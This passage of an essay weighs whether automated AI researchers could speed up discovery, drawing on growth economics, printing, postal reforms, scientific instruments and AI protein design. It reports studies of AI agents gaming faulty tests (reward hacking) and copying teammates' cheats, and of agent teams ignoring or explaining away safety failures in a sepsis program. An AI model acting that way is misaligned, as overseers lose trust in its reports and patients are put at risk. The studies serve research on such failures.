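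David Roodman makes the best statistical case for a smooth acceleration, in a post for Open Philanthropy. Roodman's equation lets growth rise with the size of the economy and adds random shocks. In 10,000 simulations using one set of values, the real series mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles, which is a very good fit. But the timing varies enormously between simulations. In a sample of twenty, one economy explodes by 3000 BC, while some still haven't by AD 5000. Roodman also accepts that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern. Garfinkel points out that Roodman mostly tested the smooth curve against a constant growth rate, which hardly anybody defends, rather than against a single step up.

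Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had commented on Garfinkel's draft, accepted much of the criticism of the data. Growth looks faster between AD 1 and 1500 than in the ten thousand years before, but an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of AD 1 could change that, and Christiano thought the real error might well be twofold or more. He still preferred the smooth curve, partly for reasons unrelated to the early data. The usual rival theory divides history into three periods of steady growth, for foraging, farming and industry. It has more adjustable numbers than the smooth curve, since it needs a growth rate for each period and dates for the changes. A theory with many adjustable numbers can fit almost anything, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. Christiano also argued that the three periods fit the data after 1500 terribly, although those are the only data Garfinkel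 trusts, and that people believe in sharp revolutions because of the same historical guesswork Garfinkel rejects elsewhere. Another participant in the exchange found the argument from simplicity only mildly persuasive and pointed out that many industries grow quickly for a while and then level off.

Christiano is right that nobody should assume a sudden break merely because textbooks describe one. But the data after 1500 are less decisive than he suggests, because a single transition that took three centuries would also look like continuous acceleration while it was happening. Wage evidence from England offers a small independent check. Kremer's fitted line implies that technology should have improved by about a quarter between 1250 and 1600, but the English evidence shows no productivity growth in those years. England may have been slow to adopt what others invented, but the result fits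 a late start to growth better than a smooth rise.

If growth stepped up only once, it may do so again, but we can't predict when from the historical record. Kremer's theory that more people have more ideas could be true whether growth accelerated smoothly or jumped, since other things also affect growth and could have hidden the effect of population for centuries.

### More researchers, but no faster growth

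The data for the last hundred years are much better, and they contradict the simplest version of the theory. If β were 0, as in Kremer's first equation, the growth rate should have risen along with the number of researchers. Instead, US output per head has kept growing at about 2% a year while research has expanded many times over.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of people working to improve it. They estimated the number of people from research spending. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an Asterisk article that disputes their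 conclusion, summarises their other cases. American crop yields rose by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the whole economy, research effort has risen about twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed. The economists estimate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per head growing at a constant rate, as Tom Relihan reports for MIT Sloan.

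Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages, and their result would look different in absolute terms. Each doubling of chip density adds as many transistors as all the earlier doublings together, so an engineer today may well add more transistors than one in 1971 did. But economic growth is also a percentage, so theirs is the right measure for growth forecasts. An OECD essay reviewed the replies to Bloom and colleagues and found "considerable consensus about what the data show". Constant percentage growth has tended to need more and more research, and the disagreement is over why.

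*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) is the main challenge to Bloom and colleagues, who infer the number of ideas from growth. With that method, anything that stops an idea from raising output looks like a shortage of ideas. If farmers did not buy better seeds, yields would stagnate even though research had succeeded. Fort and colleagues instead use patents to measure ideas. They matched American patents to census records of every private firm with employees between 1977 and 2021. Research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, as Bloom and colleagues would expect. But patents per research dollar rose, and so did breakthrough patents, meaning those that differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. When a firm raised its research spending by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.6% in the late 1970s and by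 4.8% in the 2010s. Patents also predicted a firm's growth as well as they ever had, but the growth that patents do not explain declined.

Asterisk concludes that markets have become worse at rewarding good ideas. It cites evidence that less productive firms have been gaining market share from more productive ones, and that a new patent now adds less to a company's share price. But patents may not be a steady measure of ideas. Firms may be patenting a larger share of their inventions, and Fort and colleagues warn that the ideas that matter most for growth may be unpatented. They also find that patents still predict growth, which makes it less likely that the measure is unsteady but doesn't rule it out.

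Forecasts depend heavily on which side is right. If ideas have become harder to find, automated researchers will face the same difficulty and will need to multiply quickly to overcome it. If ideas are plentiful and markets are slow to use them, automated researchers could produce many more ideas with little effect on growth. In either case, more researchers have not brought faster growth, though growth might have slowed much more without them.

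### How many researchers could AI add?

Chan and colleagues base their estimate of millions of researchers on how much text AI systems can produce. Language models write in tokens, which are fragments about the length of a short word. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. The paper counts each run as one researcher's working day, so 10 trillion tokens a day is equivalent to 20 million researchers. It allows for a tenfold error in either direction, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies now employ.

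The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power than today's, which may be wrong. The 500,000 tokens come from models that could not do an expert's work, and a model that could might have to think for much longer. The estimate also leaves no computing power for experiments or for customers, who pay for the computers. If an expert's day took a hundred times as many tokens and the company used only a tenth of its computers for automated researchers, the 20 million would shrink to 20,000, still several times the present staff.

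Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, partly because of better software. At that pace, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold in months or years. They say the same growth took American researchers seven decades, but that seems too short. The figures they cite, from Bloom and colleagues, show research effort rising twentyfold since the 1930s, as Asterisk reports them. At that rate, a hundredfold rise would take more than a century.

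The speed of this expansion matters more than its size. With diminishing returns, a single hundredfold increase in research effort speeds up progress for a while, and then growth returns to its old rate. With r at 0.32, the value Erdil and Besiroglu use for the American economy, the increase would eventually leave technology about 4.4 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. For technology to keep growing by 30% a year, research effort would have to more than double every year. A human workforce that doubles every 13 years could not do this, but copies of a program might, for as long as the software kept getting cheaper to run or its owners kept buying computers.

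A copy also starts work knowing everything the original knows, while a person needs more than twenty years of upbringing and education. A company can store a program indefinitely, so the program need not lose skills as the Tasmanians did.

### Do copies add what people add?

Copies of an AI may duplicate each other's work, as human researchers do, which would push λ below 1. At a λ of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in researchers makes discovery only ten times as fast, and at 0.25 only about three times. Chan and colleagues list duplication among the things that could hold back an intelligence explosion. They add that some problems have to be solved in sequence, so extra researchers would have to wait for earlier results.

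The historical evidence about λ conflicts. Kremer combined the long population record with the steady growth of rich countries and estimated λ at 1.2, which would mean that people become more inventive in larger populations. Possible reasons Kremer mentions include more contact with other thinkers and more room to specialise. Patent data suggest the opposite. Fort and colleagues estimate that in the 2010s, a firm that doubled its research spending got only about 40% more patents.

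Both could be right, because they describe different kinds of expansion. As the world's population grew, people spread across different climates and trades and worked on different problems. A firm's extra researchers work on much the same projects as their colleagues, and the best projects are probably already under way. Millions of AI copies in one company's data centres would be more like the firm's extra researchers. They would be easier to coordinate than human staff, since a program can assign the tasks and every copy can read the others' notes. Good coordination would prevent most accidental repetition, but it would not create more promising projects.

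Copies of an AI could also fail together, whereas Kremer's model assumes that each person has an independent chance of making a discovery. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem and a thousand people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Now suppose an AI model has the right background for one such problem in ten, and each copy has an independent 1 in 100 chance of solving the problem when it does. The average copy's chance is also 1 in 1,000, but a thousand copies solve the problem only about 10% of the time. A million copies do no better, because they all lack the right background for the other nine problems in ten.

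The numbers are invented, and real copies may overlap less. Two copies given the same problem can take different routes, because chance affects what a model writes. Developers can also give copies different instructions, or run several models with different training. Even so, a count of researcher-days overstates the value of a workforce whose members share blind spots. Chan and colleagues make the related point that a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. They count this as a reason for optimism about AI progress, because a better model would then be worth more than the extra copies their equation assumes.

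The variety of people's circumstances is harder to replace. Most of the people in Kremer's data were farmers or foragers who found improvements while they worked. As the population grew, families settled new valleys with new soils and pests, so there were new problems to solve as well as more people to solve them. Automated researchers would mostly work on problems that people gave them, so they could still draw on the variety of human life, unless relying on AI led people to ask the same questions. Kremer's evidence therefore better supports a forecast in which AI works throughout the economy, and learns from that work, than one in which it works only in laboratories.

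People also buy things. In several growth models that Kremer cites, research output rises faster than population because an invention earns more when there are more customers. In Allen's account of the Industrial Revolution, inventors likewise built labour-saving machines only where they expected enough buyers. A copy of an AI uses chips and electricity but does not need food, clothes or a house. Its owner receives whatever it earns and may spend the money or invest it in more copies.

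This is a minor obstacle for research on AI itself, because an AI company benefits directly from its own better software, even without other customers. It could matter much more elsewhere. If automated researchers invented many new consumer goods while most people's incomes stayed the same, firms would have little reason to develop most of them. But the size of the market depends on total spending rather than the number of people, so a population that shared widely in the gains from AI could provide the demand without growing.

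## Did cheaper communication speed up discovery, and does AI make it cheaper still?

Kremer's theory that more people have more ideas assumes that everyone can use an idea as soon as someone has it, which was far from true for most of history. Before about 1450, ideas travelled through Europe by word of mouth or in hand-copied texts, and many never reached anyone who could improve on them. If this held discovery back, printing and cheap post could have sped it up without any rise in population. AI might do the same, because it makes stored knowledge easier to reach and lets automated researchers share results immediately.

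### Printing and the Republic of Letters

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable metal type in Mainz by about 1450. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in 1979 that the press changed science by making it easier for scholars to compare texts. Someone who depended on manuscripts might travel for weeks to consult one copy, and every copyist added mistakes. With printed books, an astronomer could lay Ptolemy's ancient account of the planets beside Copernicus's and see where they disagreed. Readers could also report errors to the printer, so a second edition might be better than the first.

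Books were slow to appear, so scholars sent newer results by letter. From the sixteenth century to the eighteenth, scholars who wrote to each other across Europe called their network the Republic of Letters. Custom obliged them to answer letters and pass on news, whatever the other person's country or religion, and Joel Mokyr credits the network with creating a competitive market for ideas. A few members, including the French friar Marin Mersenne, handled much of the correspondence. In 1644 the Italian Evangelista Torricelli filled a glass tube with mercury, turned it upside down in a bowl, and saw the mercury sink to a height of about 76 centimetres and stay there. Mersenne brought the news to France, where Blaise Pascal repeated the experiment. In 1648 Pascal's brother-in-law carried a tube up a mountain and found that the mercury stood lower at the top. Within four years, people in two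 countries had found a result, checked it, and shown that the weight of the air holds the mercury up.

Stories like this explain how communication could speed up discovery, but not by how much. To measure the effect, economists look for places where communication became cheaper at different times or by different amounts.

### Presses, cities and professors

In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), the economist Jeremiah Dittmar compared European cities that got a printing press before 1500 with similar cities that did not. The cities with presses grew 60% faster between 1500 and 1600, though they had grown no faster before printing arrived.

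Printers might have chosen cities that were about to grow. To rule this out, he used distance from Mainz as an instrument for whether a city got a press. Good type required a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony. For decades few people knew the recipe besides Gutenberg's associates and their apprentices, who settled more often in cities near Mainz. In 1500, forty of Europe's hundred largest cities still had no press. If distance from Mainz affected growth only through printing, the extra growth of nearby cities shows the presses' effect.

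Two checks support using distance from Mainz as the instrument. It predicted a city's growth in the century after 1500 but not in the century before, and using distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg instead gave no significant effect. By this method, a press made a city an estimated 78% larger by 1600 than it would otherwise have been, but the margin of error runs from almost no effect to a tripling.

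City growth is also only an indirect sign of discovery. Dittmar attributes the faster growth of cities with presses mainly to commerce, because presses printed hundreds of arithmetic books and manuals that taught merchants to calculate interest, convert currencies and keep accounts. The advantage was largest in ports, and in cities without a port it was small enough that it could be due to chance. He thinks printing did less to spread industrial techniques, which moved mostly with skilled workers. Economists have also found no sign that printing affected productivity in whole economies. England had its first press in 1476, but its productivity did not begin to grow until about 1600.

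A later draft, *The Economic Origins of Modern Science* (Dittmar, 2019), looks at science itself, using 8,357 yearly salary records from seven Italian universities. Before printing, the median professor earned about as much as a skilled worker. Afterwards the median professor earned twice as much, and professors of subjects such as anatomy, astronomy and mathematics gained the most. A professor's pay also rose sharply after he published a scientific work. The share of teaching devoted to science, which had been flat or falling, began to rise. In Germany, graduates became more likely to take up scientific careers.

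Books became much cheaper over the same period, though it is hard to say by how much. Dittmar finds that their absolute price fell by 2.4% a year from the 1460s to the early 1600s, or about ninefold over ninety years. He also writes that a book often cost a year's wages in 1460 and less than a day's by the mid-1500s, a fall of more than two-hundredfold. The larger figure probably compares expensive early volumes with small, cheap later ones.

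The method here is weaker than in the study of cities. Nearly all the places that mattered for science would have got a press early wherever they were, so distance from Mainz can't separate those with printing from those without. That leaves a comparison of before and after printing, at a time when much else was changing. Dittmar's best reply is that pay for teachers of humanist subjects, part of the revival of classical learning, was already rising before printing while science pay was not, and the trend turned towards science only after printing. The change also came before the Protestant Reformation. This makes it likely that printing raised the demand for scientists. In the idea production function, that would raise R, the amount of research effort, and possibly also what each researcher achieves.

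### Cheap letters in Britain, reliable ones in America

Before 1840 the British Post Office charged by distance and number of sheets. A three-sheet letter from London to Edinburgh cost 39½ pence, between a tenth and a fifth of a professor's daily pay. On 10 January 1840 the government introduced the Penny Post, which carried any letter up to half an ounce anywhere in the country for a penny. The three-sheet letter then cost two pence. Britons posted 73 million letters in 1839 and 151 million in 1840.

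*A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Hanlon, Heblich and colleagues, 2022) uses this reform to test whether cheaper letters spread scientific knowledge. The reform suits the test because people had few other ways to communicate over long distances, and because postage fell much more between distant towns than between neighbouring ones. The economists examined 389 articles that British-based scientists published between 1830 and 1849 in *Philosophical Transactions*, the Royal Society's journal. Scientists at the time cited people by name rather than by publication, so the economists worked out who each person was and where they lived. This gave them 1,251 citations to living scientists in Britain.

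Before the 1840 postage reform, scientists in towns with 10% higher postage between them cited each other about 11% less. After it, the same difference in the old rates went with only about 3% fewer citations, so the reform had removed about 70% of the gap. The remaining gap presumably reflected other effects of distance, such as the difficulty of meeting. Most pairs of towns had no citations at all, so the strictest versions of the estimate use only a few hundred observations, but they give slightly larger effects.

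Hanlon and colleagues located 7,172 patents filed in England and Wales over the same twenty years. They calculated how much the Penny Post had improved each town's access by letter to the rest of the country, allowing for the growth of the railways. They left out London, which produced far more patents than anywhere else. A town whose access improved by one standard deviation more than another's, a typical difference between towns, gained 2.2% to 3.3% more patents. This evidence is weak, since an effect this large would turn up by chance somewhat less than one time in ten. A version of the calculation that included districts without their own post town gave a larger and more certain effect.

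American evidence points the same way, though the reform there made the post more reliable rather than cheaper. Politicians used to give post office jobs to their supporters, and a new postmaster in New York once found several hundred bags of forgotten mail around the building. The Pendleton Act of 1883 replaced this system with competitive exams in 23 large cities, and an 1893 order extended the exams to more than 500 others. *Strengthening State Capacity* (Aneja and Xu, 2022) uses records from 2,800 cities between 1875 and 1905 to compare reformed cities with cities the reform had not yet reached. Reformed offices made fewer delivery errors and handled more mail per worker. Patenting rose in their cities, and more of the patents linked inventors and businesses in different places. But better post also made it easier to send applications to the patent office, so some of the rise may reflect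 more applications rather than more invention.

### More ideas, or the same ideas in new places?

Apart from Dittmar's work on professors, these studies estimate the effect of communication by comparing places, so they can't measure a gain that all places shared. They are better evidence about where ideas moved than about whether the total amount of discovery rose.

To separate the effect of cheaper post from other changes, Hanlon and colleagues' citation study removes anything that raised or lowered all of a town's citations in a given decade. If every scientist cited ten people both before and after 1840, but replaced some neighbours with distant colleagues, the study would report a large effect even though nobody had used more of other people's work. The average town outside London also filed about 80% more patents in the 1840s than in the 1830s. Cheap post may have caused much of that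 rise or almost none of it. The method can't tell us which, because it measures only the difference between towns that gained a lot from the 1840 postal reform and towns that gained a little.

The review series New Things Under the Sun concludes from the Penny Post and three studies of the early American internet that places far from the centres of invention gain most when communication gets cheaper. However, some of the new patents in those places may have displaced patents elsewhere.

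Printing raises a similar difficulty. Deaths outnumbered births in cities at the time, so cities grew by attracting migrants. Dittmar notes that presses drew booksellers, students and universities. If these would otherwise have gone to another city, the press partly moved growth from one city to another. His instrumental-variable estimate implies that printing accounted for 68% of city growth in the sixteenth century, but only if presses did not slow growth in cities without them. He offers evidence for that assumption, but 68% is hard to believe given that economists have found no effect of printing on whole economies.

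I expect total discovery rose at least a little, because people who know more about each other's work should waste less effort repeating it.

 

Even so, a single fall in the cost of communication speeds up growth only temporarily. Suppose cheaper post doubled θ, so that every researcher achieved twice as much. With r at 0.32, the value for the American economy, and λ at 1, technology would eventually be about 25% more advanced than otherwise. For communication to keep speeding up growth, its cost has to keep falling, and each fall has to help research as much as the last.

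### What AI makes cheaper

A scientist can now ask a language model to explain a paper from an unfamiliar field, or to search thousands of papers for a method that might help. Each automated researcher can also read everything the others write as soon as they write it. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) tested whether this sharing helps by building a server where groups of AI agents, which are language models that use tools and work through many steps on their own, could post research papers and read one another's. The groups had to find better ways of prompting a small language model to solve 500 mathematics problems.

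One group of agents wrote forty papers, reading its earlier ones as it went, and raised the model's score from 70.2% to 78.2%. Several groups that shared their papers improved faster and reached nearly 80%, but they used more computing, and their final gain was only about a fifth larger than the single group's. Some of the gain was specific to those 500 problems, since the best method raised scores on other tests by only 3.3% on average. The agents used models from early 2025, which are much weaker than today's.

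Finding ideas has sped up more than checking them. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave large groups of AI agents a field, access to papers and software, and no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that reviewing it all would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. They also cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists, in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

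In Mersenne's day a result took far longer to produce than to read, so one person could keep up with many correspondents. AI agents can produce a result in less time than it takes someone to read it. In mathematics, software can check a proof step by step, which removes much of this difficulty. But the software can't decide whether a result is worth having, and outside mathematics someone usually has to repeat an experiment to check it. Once reading takes almost no effort, making it easier still will do little for discovery unless checking gets easier too.

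### More papers on a narrower range of topics

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), later accepted by *Nature*, examines 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. A language model trained to recognise AI use from titles and abstracts identified about 311,000 of them, or 0.75%, as having used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. But the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and later papers that built on the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often.

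To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared how widely the points spread in equal samples of AI papers and other papers. The 4.63% is therefore a gap between the two kinds of paper, not a contraction of science as a whole, which would hardly be possible when AI papers are fewer than one in a hundred. The 22% concerns how papers that build on the same result cite one another. Those that build on an ordinary result often do, while those that build on an AI result tend to cite only the original. They also find that some papers that don't cite each other are extremely similar, a sign that researchers were unknowingly duplicating work. Duplication lowers λ, which easier communication should raise.

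The scientists who took up AI may already have been more productive. Hao and colleagues still find a gap in output when they compare people with similar early careers, but they accept that they can't fully establish the cause. Most of the AI in their data is older than today's language models. It includes tools that find patterns in large datasets, and they think the narrowing happened because scientists used these tools where data were already plentiful.

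If so, AI might instead widen the range of research when it supplies data that were missing. AlphaFold2, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study by Hill and Stein, who found that after AlphaFold2's release, basic research increased on proteins whose structure had been unknown, compared with proteins whose structure was already on record.

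Bazzichi and colleagues modelled how firms choose between incremental and radical inventions. In the model, an invention combines two existing ideas, and combinations of more distant ideas succeed less often but are worth more when they do. AI raises the chance of success at every distance, and raises it most for distant combinations, so at first firms become more ambitious. But rivals also have AI, and a successful inventor holds a monopoly only until somebody makes the next invention. As inventions arrive faster, a radical one earns money for less time. Under some conditions, firms return to safe, incremental combinations once AI does more than a certain share of the research. Knowledge may still grow faster, because small inventions come more often, or its growth may rise and then fall.

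The economist Joshua Gans reached nearly the opposite result. In his models, as Bazzichi and colleagues summarise them, moderately capable AI favours incremental research and only highly capable AI favours novel work. We therefore can't predict from theory which kind of research automated researchers will favour. The warning about short monopolies also applies mainly to competing firms. A company that uses AI to improve its own AI, or a publicly funded laboratory, has less reason to fear that a rival will cut short its profits.

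### When agents read one another's work

Cheap communication spreads mistakes as well as discoveries. Early presses printed astrological almanacs and manuals for witch-hunters alongside works of astronomy. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether cheating spreads between AI agents in the same way, using 17 experiments and about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the program's tests was faulty, and an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Honest agents could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. In most experiments, agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work.

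| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| An empty record, and a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| A record of honest work only | 4% |
| A record with a cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Rejecting bad work was therefore not enough once other agents had seen it. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. An agent that had seen an accepted cheat was also more likely to cheat on its next problem, but this effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over from written notes.

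More encouragingly, a warning from an honest agent cut the number of agents who copied a teammate's cheat from 61 of 80 to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and set only programming tasks, so the results don't show how often cheating would spread in real research. They do suggest that the usefulness of a shared archive of agents' work depends on how well entries are checked before they are added. If a flawed method is approved, thousands of agents may build on it before anybody notices.

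Agents can also communicate well and still neglect the result as a whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping costs low, and these goals conflicted. Either a single agent did the whole job or a manager agent divided it among eight others. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tried, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. Two older models showed almost no gap.

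The cause was largely what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely to test the finished program, and when they did find a problem, they often ignored it or explained it away. Neither a group chat nor reviewing one another's work reliably helped. It did help to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anything, and to have the manager write down at the start what the system must achieve.

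Srinivasan and colleagues measured a choice between safety and cost, not the quality of research, so their findings apply to automated science only by analogy. A research project has the same weakness, because each part can look sound while the conclusion is wrong. Making an agent responsible for the conclusion takes little effort, so this is a smaller obstacle than a shortage of promising projects or of people to check the results.

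## Did new instruments open new fields, and can AI build or replace them?

Some historians think many fields of science began when a new instrument let people see or measure something previously unknown. If they are right, forecasts of automated research depend on both where new instruments will come from and how many researchers there will be. Instruments matter more in some fields than others, since mathematicians need almost no equipment, while biologists need laboratories and AI researchers need a great deal of computing power.

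### Instruments before theories

Before 1608 astronomers could measure a planet's position but could not see its shape. That year a spectacle maker in the Netherlands tried to patent a tube with a lens at each end, and within two years Galileo had found the moons of Jupiter. Times Higher Education's *Tools for an ideas trade* traces the telescope and the microscope to glassmakers, who by the 1600s could make reasonably transparent glass. But Italian craftsmen had been making spectacles since about 1290, so better glass can't be the whole explanation.

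In 1665 the English experimenter Robert Hooke published drawings of a flea and of the tiny compartments in cork, which he named cells. About ten years later the Dutch draper Antoni van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria, which no theory had led anybody to expect. Hooke had also built an air pump for Robert Boyle, who put a mercury tube like Torricelli's inside it. As the pump drew out the air, the mercury in the tube sank almost to the level of that in the bowl. Pascal's brother-in-law had climbed a mountain to lower the air pressure a little. With the pump, Boyle could remove most of the air from a glass vessel whenever he liked.

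The historian of science Derek de Solla Price argued in the 1980s that craftsmen and experimenters often built an instrument first, and that theorists then had to explain what it revealed. Textbooks tend to describe the reverse, with a scientist forming a theory and then building an instrument to test it. The electric battery fits Price's pattern. Alessandro Volta announced it in 1800, and by 1807 Humphry Davy had used batteries to discover sodium and potassium, although chemists still disagreed about how a battery worked. In other cases the theory came first. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists spent decades building a detector sensitive enough to find them, which they did in 2015.

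### Krauss's counts of discoveries

To estimate how common this pattern is, Alexander Krauss assembled 761 major discoveries in *Redefining the scientific method* (2024). Of these, 533 won Nobel prizes between 1901 and 2022, and the other 228 came from seven books that each list a hundred great scientists or discoveries. Krauss then checked the methods used in the main publication behind each one. Only 71% of the discoveries combined observation, experiment and hypothesis testing, the method that textbooks teach. All of them used what Krauss calls a sophisticated method or instrument, such as an X-ray device or a statistical technique.

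In 149 of the 533 Nobel cases, the discovery was itself a new method or tool. *Discovery tools* (Krauss, 2026) examines how scientists came to invent the ten tools that led to the most later prizes. They range from X-ray diffraction (1912), which reveals how atoms are arranged in a crystal, to PCR (1985), which turns a trace of DNA into millions of copies. The inventors usually began with a fault in an existing tool. Theodor Svedberg built the ultracentrifuge, which spins samples very fast, because the microscopes of the time could not measure small particles well enough. Arne Tiselius then found the ultracentrifuge inadequate for separating proteins and invented electrophoresis, which separates them with an electric field.

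The first versions of these tools were cheap. Ernest Lawrence's first working particle accelerator cost about $470 in today's money, and Kary Mullis developed PCR with a few hundred dollars. Only four of the ten tools came from professors.

Krauss has also traced the beginnings of more than 350 scientific fields to a new method or tool, and explains much of scientific luck in the same way. Scientists reported a lucky moment in about one in six major discoveries, according to *Predictable serendipity* (2026). Krauss argues that most of these scientists had just begun using a new tool, and that other people using it would have seen the same thing. For instance, an improved microscope revealed cells, and a better spectrograph, which splits light into its colours, revealed the first planet outside the solar system.

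In the largest study, *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) trained a program to recognise papers whose main contribution is a method, and ran it on more than 3 million articles. The share of such papers rose from about 20% in 1980 to about 40% in 2019. It rose in every discipline, and among little-cited papers as well as famous ones. They put the turning point in the early 1990s and credit cheap computers, the internet and the growth of large datasets.

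### Did the tools speed discovery up?

These studies make it hard to believe that science advances by thought alone, but they don't measure how much tools speed it up. Nobel committees reward tools that worked, so the list of winners leaves out inventors whose devices revealed nothing. We therefore can't learn from it how often a new tool leads to a discovery. Nor can we learn this from the unknown inventors who succeeded with cheap equipment, since many others like them may have failed.

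Krauss also defines a method so broadly that every discovery almost inevitably used one. The definition includes mathematics, so Roger Penrose's 1965 proof about black holes counts as a discovery that needed a sophisticated method, though Penrose needed no equipment.

The rise in methods papers is better evidence that scientists now spend more effort on tools. The date of the turning point is less certain. Among the most-cited 1% of papers, the share of methods papers had been rising by 0.11 percentage points a year, then rose by 3.42 points a year between 1988 and 1991. Some of that jump may come from Web of Science, one of the two databases Krauss and colleagues used. It holds few abstracts from before 1991, and a program that sorts papers by their wording may miss methods papers when it has little text. The other database, Scopus, also shows a large rise over the four decades, so the long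 trend is probably real.

Even so, economic growth did not speed up along with it, or with rising research spending. Growth might have slowed without the new methods, but a tool can be necessary to discoveries, as writing was to all 761, without making discovery as a whole faster.

A fairer test compares similar subjects with and without a new tool. Hill and Stein made such a comparison and found that AlphaFold2 drew basic research towards proteins of unknown shape. This is good evidence that a tool can redirect research, but it doesn't show how much total research increased.

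Like cheaper post, a single better instrument raises θ and speeds up growth only for a while. An instrument that opens a new field might do more, because the easy discoveries there have not yet been made. Researchers who moved to the new field would escape the rising difficulty of the old one until they had used up the new field's easy discoveries too. This could be one reason science has kept going despite diminishing returns. If so, automated researchers will need a supply of new fields and of the instruments that open them.

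### What each field needs besides researchers

Automated researchers already have almost everything they need for mathematics. Software can check a proof within minutes, and AI has solved some of the field's most famous open problems. Astronomy, by contrast, depends heavily on new instruments. NASA began planning the James Webb Space Telescope in the 1990s and launched it in 2021, and reasoning alone could not have replaced the observations it has made since.

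Most of biology also depends on physical experiments. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) gives this as the reason AI made faster gains in mathematics and physics. The need for experiments affects how AI systems learn as well as how scientists use them. Chan and colleagues point out that models have improved quickly at mathematics and coding because they can try many answers and find out immediately which are right. In biology the feedback may be slower, more expensive and less reliable. The same is true of materials research, where a program can propose a compound for a better battery, but somebody still has to make it and charge and discharge the battery hundreds of times to see how long it lasts.

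AI can replace some measurements, but usually only after people have made many of them. AlphaFold2 can predict a protein's shape in minutes, while a laboratory might have needed years. It learned from about 170,000 known structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971. Scientists had measured nearly all of them with X-ray diffraction, nuclear magnetic resonance or electron microscopes, which are three of Krauss's ten tools. Few other parts of biology have an archive like this, so AI can't yet replace their experiments in the same way.

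### Proteins that AI designed and laboratories tested

Designing new proteins is a good test of how much laboratory work AI can replace. A common aim is to design a binder, a small protein that sticks to a chosen target, as many antibody drugs do. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models normally do this work.

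*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binders for five targets. Specialised models then filled in the amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, and chose which designs to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) stuck to their target, and every target had at least one success. In a second round, the models rewrote parts of existing antibodies and of nanobodies, which are smaller relatives of antibodies. The success rates were much higher, as one would expect when the starting point already works.

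Three months earlier, Anthropic had published a larger trial, *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026). Two Claude models received a list of targets, a computing budget and a 16,000-word guide. Over 24 to 48 hours, the models studied each target, installed publicly available design programs, and delivered 30 designs per target without human help on any design decision.

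| What the AI designed | Designs tested | Designs that bound | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New binders for five targets (GPT-6.2, with help from specialised models) | 322 | 35 | 10.9% |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (GPT-6 models) | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| Altered fragments of five antibody drugs (GPT-6 models) | 272 | 179 | 66% |
| New binders for 15 targets (Claude, running specialised programs) | 1,320 | 354 | 27% |

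The rates for new binders cannot be used to rank the two companies' models, because the targets differed and Claude could use specialised programs to design the shapes. One of those programs, RFdiffusion, reached 19% in its developers' original tests, on yet other targets. Claude can be compared directly with other designers on one protein, RBX1, where 28 of its 90 designs bound, against 9 of 245 in an open competition.

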